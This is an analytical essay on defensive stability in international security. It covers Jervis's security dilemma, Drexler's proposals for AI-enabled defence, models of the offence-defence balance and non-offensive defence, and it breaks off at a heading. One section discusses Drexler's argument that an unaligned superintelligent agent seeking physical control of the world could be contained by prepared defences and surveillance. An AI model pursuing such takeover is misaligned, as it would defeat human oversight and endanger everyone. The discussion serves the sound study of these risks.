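# Defensive stability as a strategic goal in the age of advanced AI

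## What defensive stability means and where the idea comes from

Defensive stability is a condition in which each side can defend itself reliably and none can profit from attacking. It does not require friendship, disarmament or a common government. Rivals may still distrust one another and compete for trade, technology and influence, but they can no longer conquer or disarm each other. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, used the term in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his report on advanced AI for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Since 2024 he has argued in a series of essays that great powers should prepare to make it a goal.

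A related term, strategic stability, means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Nuclear powers have mostly sought it through deterrence, which prevents attack by threatening punishment. Each keeps a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, and leaves its cities largely unprotected.

Deterrence and defence act on different parts of an attacker's calculation. An attack is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than *C* + *R*, where *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *G* is the gain from success, *C* is the cost of mounting it and *R* is the expected damage from retaliation. Deterrence works by making *R* very large, without changing *p*. Defence pushes *p* towards zero and raises *C*, so that attacking isn't worthwhile even if nobody retaliates.

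Superiority is a third route to safety, in which a single state keeps *p* high for its own attacks and low for everyone else's. This may protect the state that has it. But the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a state that is invulnerable because it is stronger than its neighbours has a secure base from which to exploit them, and they will arm in response.

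### The security dilemma

The case for aiming at defence starts from the security dilemma, the problem that what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, so they arm in reply. Jervis's example is Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as preparation for an invasion. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but he thinks the British overlooked the threat their own navy posed to German trade, whether they intended it or not.

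The mechanism doesn't require an aggressor. Jervis illustrates it with the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but each fears that the other will leave, and that fear alone may lead both to chase rabbits. For states, the stag is mutual restraint and the rabbit is arming. Each state's first choice is for both to hold back, its second is to arm alone, its third is for both to arm, and its last is to be unarmed while the other side arms.

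Good defences reduce how much a government must trust its rival before restraint makes sense. If a government scores the four outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 0, to use invented numbers, restraint is the better bet only when it sees at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will also show restraint. If good defences raise the score for being caught unprepared from 0 to 1.5, the required chance falls to one third, even though the rival has not changed. Jervis adds that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of menace.

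The result is weaker if a government would most like to be the only one armed, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round of that game, arming is the best choice whatever the other side does, and making it less bad to be the only side unarmed is not enough to change this. Defences must then remove what the government hoped to gain by attacking.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, shows how easily staff officers slide into the dilemma. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared British and Russian railway building towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Although the track would be of the same sort, he wrote that a British line alone would bring Britain "a considerable defensive advantage" and a Russian line alone would bring Russia "a considerable offensive advantage". If both built, the effects would cancel out and the money would be gone. Nicholson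 recommended building. As Jervis notes, he did not mention the possibility that neither side might build.

### Jervis's four worlds

In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, which together give four possible worlds. The first is the offence–defence balance, or how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The second is distinguishability, or whether governments can tell forces meant for defence from forces meant for attack.

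| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and pressure to strike first in a crisis | A security dilemma, but a milder one: rivals' security needs may be compatible |
| **Forces for attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy attacking forces, and aggressors give themselves away |

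In the doubly dangerous world, even contented states behave like aggressors, because attacking is the best way to protect what they have. Jervis expects decisive victories there, frequent conquest, and states that grow and shrink quickly. Where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike, an extra regiment makes its owner safer by more than it endangers the neighbour, so patient governments can usually find levels of arms acceptable to both. He thinks most of history has been like this, because fortifications favour the defender but usually come with mobile armies that could also attack.

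The outcome is harder to predict in a world where offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart but attack has the advantage. Peaceful states can buy defensive equipment and watch for states that buy offensive weapons. But if attack is strong enough, even a peaceful state may prefer to strike first. Only the doubly stable world removes both the temptation to strike first and the ambiguity about whether a state is arming for attack or defense.

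Before 1914, Europe's leaders believed that attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures, so they behaved as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world in this scheme. Jervis holds that if they had understood the technology of the day, they would have been in the doubly stable world, because Germany and France could both have made their frontiers very hard to break. If he is right, states can go to war because they wrongly believe that attack has the advantage, even when defence is stronger. Defensive stability, which amounts to entering the doubly stable world on purpose, therefore needs defences that governments recognise as effective before anyone has tested them in battle.

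Jervis's nuclear example of that world is two powers that rely on submarine-launched missiles. These missiles can destroy cities but cannot find the other side's submarines, so either power can build more of them without forcing the other to respond. Surprisingly, this form of mutual deterrence falls in the safest box of the table even though it leaves the cities undefended. In 2019, by contrast, Drexler cited deterrence as his example of a nominally defensive system with offensive potential, and he derived the security dilemma and arms races from that potential. His reasoning seems too hasty for submarine forces.

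Jervis's favourable verdict holds only if anti-submarine warfare remains ineffective and neither side treats limited nuclear strikes as a serious option, since a force that can hit selected targets in a controlled way can be used to change the status quo as well as to protect it. Drexler makes a better argument in a footnote to his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he grants that deterrence has kept nuclear relations stable but objects that it is fragile and can fail catastrophically, whereas defence would offer "security far from the brink of apocalypse". On that reading, the main advantage of defence over a well-designed deterrent is that more would survive a failure.

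### Active shields, 1986

Drexler had been working on how to protect without threatening since *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology. There he worried mainly about replicators, microscopic machines able to copy themselves, which an enemy, a hobbyist or an accident might release. Because no fixed wall would stop an organised attacker armed with replicators, he proposed "active shields", automated defences that would detect dangerous replicators and fight them, somewhat as white blood cells fight bacteria. Engineers would design these shields by running both sides of an arms race inside sealed laboratories to find the minimum a defence needs to win reliably.

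To explain why defence might prevail, Drexler pointed to immune systems, police forces and courts. He argued that they share advantages that depend little on any particular technology, such as prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. He admitted that such defences have often failed too, so the analogies show that success is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

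Drexler also applied the idea to weapons in space. Almost any system that can shoot down missiles can also shoot down a rival's defences, or blockade space so that the rival never builds any. He therefore proposed an automatic system that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whoever launched them, and would take no day-to-day orders from any general. Like a mountain range between two countries, it would obstruct both without threatening either. Other nations could inspect the key designs, components and production steps, so the proposal already combined strong defence with distinguishability.

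Drexler's strategy around the shields favored the democracies. He wanted them to keep their technological lead over the Soviet bloc while looking as unthreatening as possible. A balance of power did not reassure him, because two gunmen with weapons drawn are in balance, yet either can remove the other's threat by shooting first. His confidence in the shields also relied on this lead. He conceded that nobody could easily predict how an open-ended arms race between powers with replicating machines would go, but he expected the leader to stop others from catching up. The shields would then only have to stop what an attacker could gather in secret, a task closer to policing than to war.

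### The four steps of 2019

Section 32 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability", applies much of this to AI. An unaligned agent here is an AI system that pursues goals the people around it do not share. Drexler argues that an agent's capabilities let it dominate only when others lack them. He is responding to the common fear that an unaligned agent, once far more capable than people, would take control of the world by physical means. If people have already used equally capable AI to prepare, a hostile agent would face a world with defences in place. He names four steps towards building such defences.

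1. Red teams and blue teams compete over designs before the danger arrives. A red team looks for ways to attack a system, and a blue team designs and repairs its defences. Simulations can favour the attacker in what is physically possible while giving the defender far more resources.
2. Defenders deploy the resulting security systems early, with more hardware and computing power than they expect to need.
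3. Surveillance of the physical world continues, so that defenders can put a reliable upper limit on what any untrustworthy actor could do.
4. Security measures continue alongside it and block threats as they appear. Crude measures might mean forceful intervention or tight limits on the physical resources anyone may hold; Drexler expects better designs to manage with milder ones.

The laboratory arms race of 1986 is now the first step. The section headed "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities" also keeps the old assumption that civilisation as a whole mobilises enormous resources before any serious opponent acts.

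Drexler says little about states in these pages. He mentions the security dilemma, then explicitly sets aside questions of human perceptions, preferences and choices to imagine "impartial, genuinely defensive security services". He leaves open who would run them and under what law, which is a large omission because the surveillance and enforcement in the last two steps describe a powerful police force. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a later treatment of active shields, discusses this danger more openly. It proposes dividing the shield among many components that monitor one another and can together overpower any component that goes rogue. It argues that the worst people would want to control a single world authority, and that everyone would be at risk if that authority failed.

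### From hostile machines to rival powers

Drexler's essays of 2024 to 2026, published in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, focus on great powers. The opponent is now another government with nuclear weapons, a large economy and advanced AI of its own, and he no longer wants anyone to rely on a lead. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that no competitor can confidently predict the pace of AI advances, the new weapons a rival may develop, or the outcome of a war with adaptive AI on both sides. If one power expected a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, its adversary might strike before the lead took effect. Drexler proposes that states keep competing for now while preparing plans for a late pivot to defence.

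This change removes the basis for the earlier arguments. Shields that can handle whatever a criminal gathers in secret may not handle what a continent can produce, and a rival state will not wait while the other side prepares. In the essays, Drexler therefore bases his case that defence can win on production instead.

By "advanced AI" Drexler means a comprehensive range of highly effective AI services, which he also calls "steerable superintelligence", treated as a resource that people apply to tasks. The services would work more like an organisation than a mind. Several systems propose competing plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and others check the work. Such services would supply what he calls "implementation capacity", the ability to design, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning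 an AI Arms Race*, from May 2025, he says he is more confident that this capacity will expand greatly over the long term than he is in any forecast of next year's developments.

Implementation capacity matters because it could make defensive deployments far larger than offensive ones. Drexler thinks the term "defense-dominant technologies" is misleading because it assumes that offensive and defensive forces are roughly equal in size. Suppose that stopping an attack costs five times as much as mounting it. With equal budgets, the attacker wins. But if each side spends ten times as much on defence as its rival spends on attack, each can stop the other's attacks with half its defence budget.

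But fast production does not in itself favour defence. A factory that can make interceptors in a month can presumably make missiles in a month, and a government that breaks an agreement could use the same capacity to rearm. The imbalance in favour of defence has to come from both sides deciding to limit their attacking forces, and from each being able to check that the other has done so. The great-power version relies on an agreement to keep attacking forces small, whereas the 1986 version relied on a technological lead.

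### What the proposal needs in order to work

Drexler nowhere sets out the requirements as a single list, but his argument depends on at least these:

- AI has to become very good at engineering and remain under human direction while it does the work. Drexler does not assume a general solution to the problem of aligning autonomous agents. He does assume that people can get highly capable services without first building agents they cannot control.
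- Effective defences have to be physically possible, with a margin of safety, against attacks that no one has yet attempted. More production helps only where some design works.
- Rivals must be able to verify that forces are defensive without learning secrets that would help them attack. Drexler's answer is structured transparency, meaning arrangements that reveal agreed facts to a rival or overseer while keeping other information secret.
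- The two sides have to deploy roughly in step. A state that finished its shield years before its rival would have the invulnerability that Jervis warned about, and the rival might attack while it still could.
- Protection has to extend to small groups and accidents, which no treaty between governments deters, and the surveillance this takes must not become a means of domination itself.
- Governments have to prefer a secure share of growing wealth to a gamble on dominance. Drexler expects AI-driven abundance to push them that way, because the difference between half and nine tenths of a vastly larger total matters less than the risk of losing all of it. His reasoning assumes that each further gain is worth less to a government than the one before. That seems fair for consumption. It fits poorly a leader who wants to be ahead of a rival for its own sake, and Drexler himself accepts that abundance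 changes motives without making anyone secure.

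## How to measure whether attack or defence has the advantage

Drexler's proposal depends on how much it costs to stop an attack compared with mounting one. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to seize territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The idea extends to other kinds of attack, so let *R* be the attacker's cost of winning divided by the defender's cost of preventing it. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, *R* is 3 and defence has the advantage. If $200,000 would be enough, *R* is 0.2 and attack has the advantage.

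An attacker must spend at least *R* × *D* to defeat a defender who spends *D*, so defence holds while the attacker's spending, *A*, is less than *R* × *D*. A defender who expects an attack of size *A* must therefore spend more than *A* ÷ *R*, which is a third of the attacker's spending when *R* is 3 and five times the attacker's spending when *R* is 0.2.

*R* is narrower than what many people mean by the offence–defence balance. Jervis also counted the advantage a state gets from striking first, which Glaser and Kaufmann treat separately. The difference is important in a crisis, because two countries may each be nearly impossible to conquer and still have a strong reason to bomb first if aircraft parked on runways are easy targets.

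*R* also depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the opponents. The ratio for invading an island will differ from the ratio for blockading it. So Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offence–defence balance than of "the" balance.

### Whether scale can make up for a bad ratio

In a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler claims that the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" is misleading because states could deploy far more defence than attack. We can test this claim with the rule above.

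Suppose *R* is 0.2 and two states each spend 100 on defence. Each state's defence holds only while its rival spends less than 20 (0.2 × 100) on attack. If better factories let both states build ten times as much of everything, the outcome stays the same, because both sides of the inequality are multiplied by ten. Growth helps the defender only if attacking forces grow more slowly than defending forces.

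| Case, with *R* = 0.2 | Rival's attack | Own defence | Attack must stay below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attacking force | 15 | 100 | 20 | Defence holds |
| Larger attacking force | 50 | 100 | 20 | Defence fails |
| Both sides of the contest grow tenfold | 500 | 1,000 | 200 | Defence fails |
| Defence grows tenfold, attack stays at 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 200 | Defence holds |
| Defender is far richer than the rival | 100 | 600 | 120 | Defence holds |

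Defensive stability can't depend on the defender being much richer, because two states cannot both be far richer than each other. But both can limit the share of their budgets that they spend on attack. Suppose each has a military budget *B*, spends an amount *a* on attack and spends the rest on defence. Both are safe only while *a* < *R*(*B* − *a*), which rearranges to *a* < *B* × *R*/(1 + *R*). If *R* is 3, each can spend up to three quarters of its budget on attack without endangering the other. The limit falls to half if *R* is 1, and to one sixth if *R* is 0.2. The example of 100 on defence and 20 on attack is exactly at this last limit, because 20 is one sixth of the total budget of 120.

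So Drexler is right that a poor ratio doesn't rule out mutual protection. He also doesn't claim that volume alone is enough, since the same note pairs mass deployment with verification that would prevent new offensive systems. But I think "misleading" is too strong, because *R* determines how much cheating a defence can withstand. Suppose both states promise to have no attacking forces and each spends 100 on defence. To break through, a cheat would have to hide forces worth 20 if *R* is 0.2, and 300 if *R* is 3. Technologies that favour defence allow a looser cap on attacking forces and give inspectors more time to notice a violation, whoever enforces the cap.

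Scale could help most against existing arsenals. *A* in the rule is the whole attacking force, not just this year's purchases, so a state that already owns missiles worth 50 is over the limit of 20 before any agreement starts. To fix this, it could scrap missiles worth more than 30, or its rival could build up defences worth more than 250. Drexler means the second option when he writes that massive defensive deployment could neutralise existing offensive systems. A growing defence can eventually overtake an existing arsenal, as long as nobody adds to that arsenal.

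### When the ratio changes with scale

This all assumes that *R* stays the same as budgets grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that it often won't. They start from a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments by the two sides. One can use it to find the investment ratio at which the attacker reaches a certain level of success, or how well the attacker does at a given ratio. They write the ratio as defence over attack, so a higher number means an easier attack. I have inverted it here to match *R*.

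One model of a ground invasion has a front with ten points where the attacker might break through. Neither side can usefully put more than one unit of force at any point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make good targets for artillery. Defenders have a local advantage, because the attacker loses twice as much force at each point as the defender had there. Any attacking force that remains gets through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so its best strategy is to spread its forces evenly. The attacker's best strategy is to send the maximum of one unit to as many points as it can.

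Applying the formula with these parameters gives the following results. With three units on each side, the defender has 0.3 units at every point. The attacker sends one unit to each of three points, and at each it loses 0.6 and gets 0.4 through, for a total of 1.2. With five units on each side, the defender has 0.5 units at every point, so the attacker loses everything it sends.

| Size of the defending force | Force that gets through if the attacker is equally large | *R*, if the attacker needs one unit to get through |
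|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | No attack of any size succeeds |

Defence has a two-to-one local advantage in every row, yet as forces grow, the overall balance shifts against the defender and then back in its favour. While forces are small, extra troops help the attacker more, because it can concentrate them where the defender has few. But because space is finite, the defender eventually has enough troops to be strong everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of the search for unknown software flaws, which are also finite in number.

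The invasion model leaves out reinforcements and treats every point on the front as alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions do not change the basic mechanism. They also cite a much more complicated 1991 model by the military analyst Stephen Biddle and colleagues, which has several dozen parameters and predicts the same pattern.

Two historical examples suggest that increasing both sides' resources can favour the defender, though they can't prove much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany attacked round it in 1940. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed the gap. In 1944 the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops along the French coast, and massed their forces on five beaches. Sword Beach was congested, and the Allies were already close to the limit of how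 many troops they could usefully concentrate, so doubling both armies might have helped the Germans more.

For the pattern to appear, it is enough that four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- The defender can eventually afford to cover every point.
- At lower levels of spending, gaps remain that an attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

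Missile defence probably does not meet the condition about covering every point. In a simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the combat-modelling literature, the expected number of missiles that hit their target is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), where *A* and *D* are the numbers of attacking missiles and interceptors, *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits. If *P* is 0.9 and *Q* is 1, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred. A defender could avoid this increase only by filling the sky with so many interceptors that nothing gets past, and the interceptors would probably start to interfere with one another first. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones have a better chance of saturating the space around a target, because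 drones can hover, coordinate and fight several opponents in turn, but they call this far from certain.

This supports the argument for scale better than Drexler's footnote does. In the invasion model, once the defender has five units, the attacker can't win however much it spends, so the defender no longer needs a cap on attacking forces. Where saturation is impossible, growth on both sides makes the target less safe, and a cap is essential. A plan for defensive stability therefore has to establish whether saturation is possible in each domain. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automation to make these scale effects more important, because software is cheap to copy and robots may become cheap to build.

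A state halfway to saturation may also be worse off than when it started. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, finds a related difficulty in a model that extends the political scientist James Fearon's work on arming and war. As the advantage of attack increases, the welfare of states first falls and then rises, so a middling advantage is the worst. If that is right, a world in which attack is very strong could become worse before it became better as it moved towards defence, and a late pivot that stalled partway might leave states near the point where their welfare is lowest.

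### Many ways to attack

An attacker can also choose among different kinds of weapon, and a defence against one may be useless against another. Suppose an attacker could invade by land, attack from the air or release a pathogen, with illustrative *R* values of 3, 1 and 0.2 respectively. If the attacker has 100 to spend and can put it all into whichever route looks weakest, the defender must spend more than 33 against invasion, 100 against air attack and 500 against the pathogen. Nearly four fifths of the total of 633 goes on defence against the pathogen.

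In general, the overall ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the separate 1/*R* terms, which is about 0.16 in this example. It can never be better than the worst of the separate ratios, so one neglected threat can badly weaken a defence that is excellent everywhere else. Average figures for the balance between attack and defence hide this. The formula somewhat understates the defender's position, because some defences, such as radar or hardened shelters, work against several threats at once, and an attacker can't always switch weapons quickly.

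### Whether anyone can measure it

Many political scientists doubt that this definition, though clear, corresponds to anything they can observe. In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Jack Levy complained that writers had used the term for several different things, including the ease of conquest, the characteristics of weapons, the resources each side must spend and the incentive to strike first. He thought the concept, as it stood, was too vague to be useful. Using the term only for the cost ratio answers this complaint, at least in theory.

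The ratio is harder to measure because nobody observes the smallest force that would have succeeded. We see only the wars that happened, and governments tend to start wars when they expect to win. A historian who counted successful invasions would therefore overestimate how easy invasion usually is.

Glaser and Kaufmann reply that critics have exaggerated the difficulty of measuring the balance between attack and defence. They propose to estimate it by assuming that both sides choose good strategies for the forces they have, which is roughly what war planners already do. During the Cold War, analysts disagreed about how large a force NATO would need to hold off a Soviet invasion, but they were estimating a definite quantity. They often started from the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack.

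Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, disputes the idea that technology determines the balance between attack and defence. On the usual account, inventions that increase mobility, such as railways and tanks, help the attacker, while inventions that increase firepower, such as rifles and modern artillery, help the defender. Lieber examined these cases and nuclear weapons, and he disputes that innovations follow this pattern. Some examples are hard to reconcile with the usual account. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866 with a breech-loading rifle, which should have favoured the side that stayed behind cover. Defenders can also use tanks to close a gap, just as attackers can use them to exploit one. Lieber's later book, *War and the Engineers*, concludes that technology neither causes international conflict nor cures it, and that power politics matters most.

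Biddle's doubts are about how armies fight. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that force employment, meaning tactics, doctrine, skill and leadership, does at least as much to determine outcomes as the size of the armies or the sophistication of their weapons. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, distinguishes this explanation from two others in its summary of his work. Some analysts ask whether the technology of an era favours attackers or defenders in general, while others compare the equipment of two particular rivals, regardless of which one is attacking.

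Biddle's cases are good. In March 1918 the German army broke through the British lines in France with much the same technology that had produced three years of deadlock. The Germans had learned to attack with short bombardments and small groups of infantry that bypassed strongpoints. In July 1944 three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen after one of the heaviest air bombardments of the war, and a deep German defence stopped them after several miles. Someone who knew only the weapons would probably have predicted the opposite result in both battles. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) had already tried to repair the theory, rather than abandon it, by including force employment in the balance.

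Other defenders of the theory have widened it too. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, counts doctrine, geography and diplomacy as parts of the balance along with technology. That deals with Lieber's examples, but the more a theorist includes, the closer the theory comes to saying that defence wins wherever defenders happen to win. The broad version is harder to refute than one based on weapons alone, which Lieber's cases suggest is wrong, but it is less useful to a planner deciding what to build.

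*Offense-defense theory* statistically compared shifts in the balance with the number of wars and militarised disputes in the international system over time. The results cast doubt on the claims that the balance has an important effect on conflict and that it explains conflict better than rival theories. I think this is fairly strong evidence against treating the balance as a general explanation of war and peace. It is weaker evidence against using *R* for a particular pair of states, since a figure for the whole system doesn't capture how easy each border is to defend. The dispute continues. Blagden (2021) begins *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* by asking whether there is a meaningful balance that substantially affects the likelihood of war.

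Defensive stability needs usable estimates for specific defences against specific attacks, with realistic error bars, rather than the grand theory. Uncertainty about *R* makes agreements stricter and harder to reach. If analysts can say only that *R* lies between 0.1 and 0.5, a state that spends 100 on defence must insist that its rival keep its attacking forces below 10, even though 50 might be safe.

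If Biddle is right that methods of fighting matter as much as equipment, better AI planning or coordination could change *R* without changing any hardware that an inspector could count. A software update might turn a harmless drone fleet into a threat, and a cap only on the number of weapons would not account for this.

### 1914 and the ratio that leaders believe in

A would-be attacker acts on its own estimate of *R*, which may be wrong. Suppose two armies are equal in size and the true value is 2, so that either defence would easily hold. If one government believes the value is 0.8, it will expect to win by attacking, and could start a war even though its attack would fail.

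Jervis and many other scholars think a mistaken belief that attack had the advantage helped cause the First World War. Machine guns, barbed wire and quick-firing artillery had made frontal attacks far more costly, yet the powers began the war with large offensives. On 22 August 1914, about 27,000 French soldiers died in attacks near the Belgian frontier, the bloodiest day in the history of the French army. Van Evera thinks such mistakes are common and that attack has the advantage less often than people believe. If he is right, much of the danger the theory describes comes from beliefs that better information could correct.

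Relevant evidence was available before 1914. European observers had watched the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which troops dug trenches and machine guns caused terrible losses. But Japanese infantry had also taken strong positions by accepting those losses, and many officers concluded that attacks would succeed if the soldiers had enough spirit. The same battles could support either estimate of *R*, depending on how many casualties one thought an army could bear. Better measurement might not have settled that disagreement.

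Lieber's book uses newly available archives to challenge many common beliefs about the war, including the belief that leaders stumbled into it under an illusion. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the German General Staff in 1914, had warned the Kaiser years earlier that a war with France would be long and exhausting. His army nevertheless attacked through Belgium, largely to avoid the French fortresses along the shared border. He seems to have understood the power of defence and looked for a gap in it, much as attackers do in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. German leaders also feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight, which gave them a reason to accept poor odds.

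The two readings have different consequences for Drexler. If leaders in 1914 misjudged the balance between attack and defence, convincing demonstrations of defence could remove an important cause of war. If they understood it and attacked anyway, such demonstrations aren't enough, and a plan must also deal with governments that fear they will be weaker later. I suspect some leaders misjudged the balance and others understood it. French commanders seem to fit the misjudgement reading better than Moltke does. A plan for defensive stability should therefore allow for both kinds of government.

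### What AI does to the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways in which technology can shift the balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers created cyberattacks. It can change how effective a given force is, as machine guns did. Or it can increase the quantity of force that each side brings to the same contest. Implementation capacity, as Drexler calls it, mainly increases quantity, so its effect depends on whether the defender can reach saturation. AI will probably also create new forms of conflict and change how effective forces are, and nobody knows what the combined effect will be.

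Recent assessments mostly don't settle whether attack or defence has the advantage. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI in cybersecurity, where there is more evidence than in most other areas. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply some of Glaser and Kaufmann's indicators to Taiwan: cost, territorial goals, how close each side comes to the best strategy, and how each side uses its forces. They argue that drones can help Taiwan by wearing down an invading force, complicating its logistics and making the outcome harder to predict. But the balance depends partly on what the defender does, because Taiwan gains this advantage only if it buys drones cheaply, keeps production going and adapts its doctrine to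 use them.

Ammann's *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a 2026 essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, is more optimistic. Her best guess is that the world is relatively favourable to defence, though she calls this an empirical question that is hard to answer with confidence. Her main reason is that in a vast and abundant universe, fighting may be too wasteful compared with cooperating or expanding elsewhere. This is a claim about what an attacker would gain and has little to do with *R*, since conquest might take few resources and still not be worthwhile. It also offers limited reassurance about the next few decades, when rival states will still share one planet and may want the same parts of it.

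Ammann adds that if the world favours attack, there may not be much anyone can do, so people should act as though defence can win. The conclusion may be sensible, but the premise seems too pessimistic. Even if stopping an attack costs five times as much as mounting it, two equally rich states can protect themselves from each other, as long as each spends less than a sixth of its military budget on attack and can show the other this.

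## Conventional weapons that can defend but not invade

A cap on attacking forces works only if governments can agree which forces count. Classifying individual weapons is little help, because attackers and defenders both use tanks, and an invading army needs anti-aircraft guns as much as the army it is fighting. The Danish peace researcher Bjørn Møller, who claims to have coined the term "non-offensive defence", holds that no weapon is defensive in itself and applies the distinction to whole formations, their supplies and the strategies they can carry out. In *Les formes alternatives de défense* (1989), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung likewise separates defensive from offensive postures by capability rather than intention, which a government can change much faster than it can build a landing fleet.

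An invading army has to reach enemy territory, survive there while moving, and keep itself supplied. An army that lacks any one of these abilities may still fight well at home. Five features matter most:

- **Range.** A missile that flies 40 km can hit troops crossing a border but can't reach most of the country behind them. This helps less where a capital lies close to the frontier, as Seoul does.
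- **Mobility.** Armoured vehicles, bridging equipment and mobile air defences let troops advance under fire. Landing ships and transport aircraft take them across water.
- **Logistics.** A defender can draw on depots nearby, while an attacker must carry fuel and ammunition forward. Shortages of fuel and food helped to stall the Russian column north of Kyiv in March 2022.
- **Basing.** The same brigade is more threatening 10 km from a border than 500 km from it.
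- **Prepared ground.** Bunkers, minefields, buried cables and hidden stores make an army stronger only where they are.

Whether a country's forces can invade depends on the opponent. In Møller's example, Vietnam has the means to invade Cambodia but not China. A large country also needs long-range mobility just to move troops around its own territory, and that mobility gives it some ability to invade a small neighbour.

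### Non-offensive defence

West German strategists developed the modern form of the idea in the mid-1970s. Huber and Linnenkamp describe it as an alternative to NATO's plan to meet a massive Warsaw Pact attack with a mobile defence near the border. Horst Afheldt, who did most to develop it, borrowed from nuclear deterrence theory the principles that an army should give its rival no reason to strike first and should offer few targets worth striking. He therefore proposed spreading very small units evenly across the country, without massed armour that could threaten East Germany or large bases that a nuclear weapon could destroy.

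As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, an evenly spread army has few troops wherever the attacker concentrates. A study group that included Møller tried to fix this weakness with a design it called the spider and the web. The web was a network of fixed local units covering the country. The spiders were mobile forces, including some tanks, that relied on the web for support, so they could move quickly inside it but would be nearly immobilised outside it.

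Other designers preferred a barrier of automated fire along the border, or a border zone without tanks, defended by infantry with anti-tank weapons. Another approach was to leave out one component an invasion needs, such as river-crossing equipment. Møller admits that tank-free zones can be dangerous in a crisis, because if a government moves its tanks back towards the border to defend it, the other side may think an attack is coming. He suggests it may be safer to keep tanks close to where they would fight and hold the unmistakably defensive units in reserve.

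Equal forces were never the aim. The Danish researcher Anders Boserup argued in 1988 that stability has little to do with parity, a point that Science for Peace, a Canadian group, singled out as particularly important. Møller put the alternative in two inequalities. If *D* is a state's strength in defence and *O* its strength in attack, states A and B are both safe when *D*<sub>A</sub> > *O*<sub>B</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> > *O*<sub>A</sub>. Suppose both have 60 in attack and 50 in defence. They are perfectly balanced, and each can conquer the other. Now suppose A has 200 in defence and 40 in attack, while B has 60 and 20. A is much the stronger, yet neither can conquer the other. (These figures measure what forces can achieve, so the ratio *R* is already built into them.)

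Møller thought most states could move in this direction without weakening themselves. Defenders know the terrain, train on it and can fortify it, and they save the money that an expeditionary army spends on sealift, airlift and long-range strike. His critics replied that if the defender can't counterattack with armour, an aggressor whose attack fails can regroup safely in its own territory and try again. NATO also had too few troops to hold the whole inner-German border in strength, and little land behind it to give up. The US Army responded in 1982 with AirLand Battle, a doctrine that relied on attacking an invading force's flanks and rear. NATO never adopted Afheldt's design, so no one knows how his network would have fared against a Soviet tank army.

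### Gorbachev and the 1990 treaty

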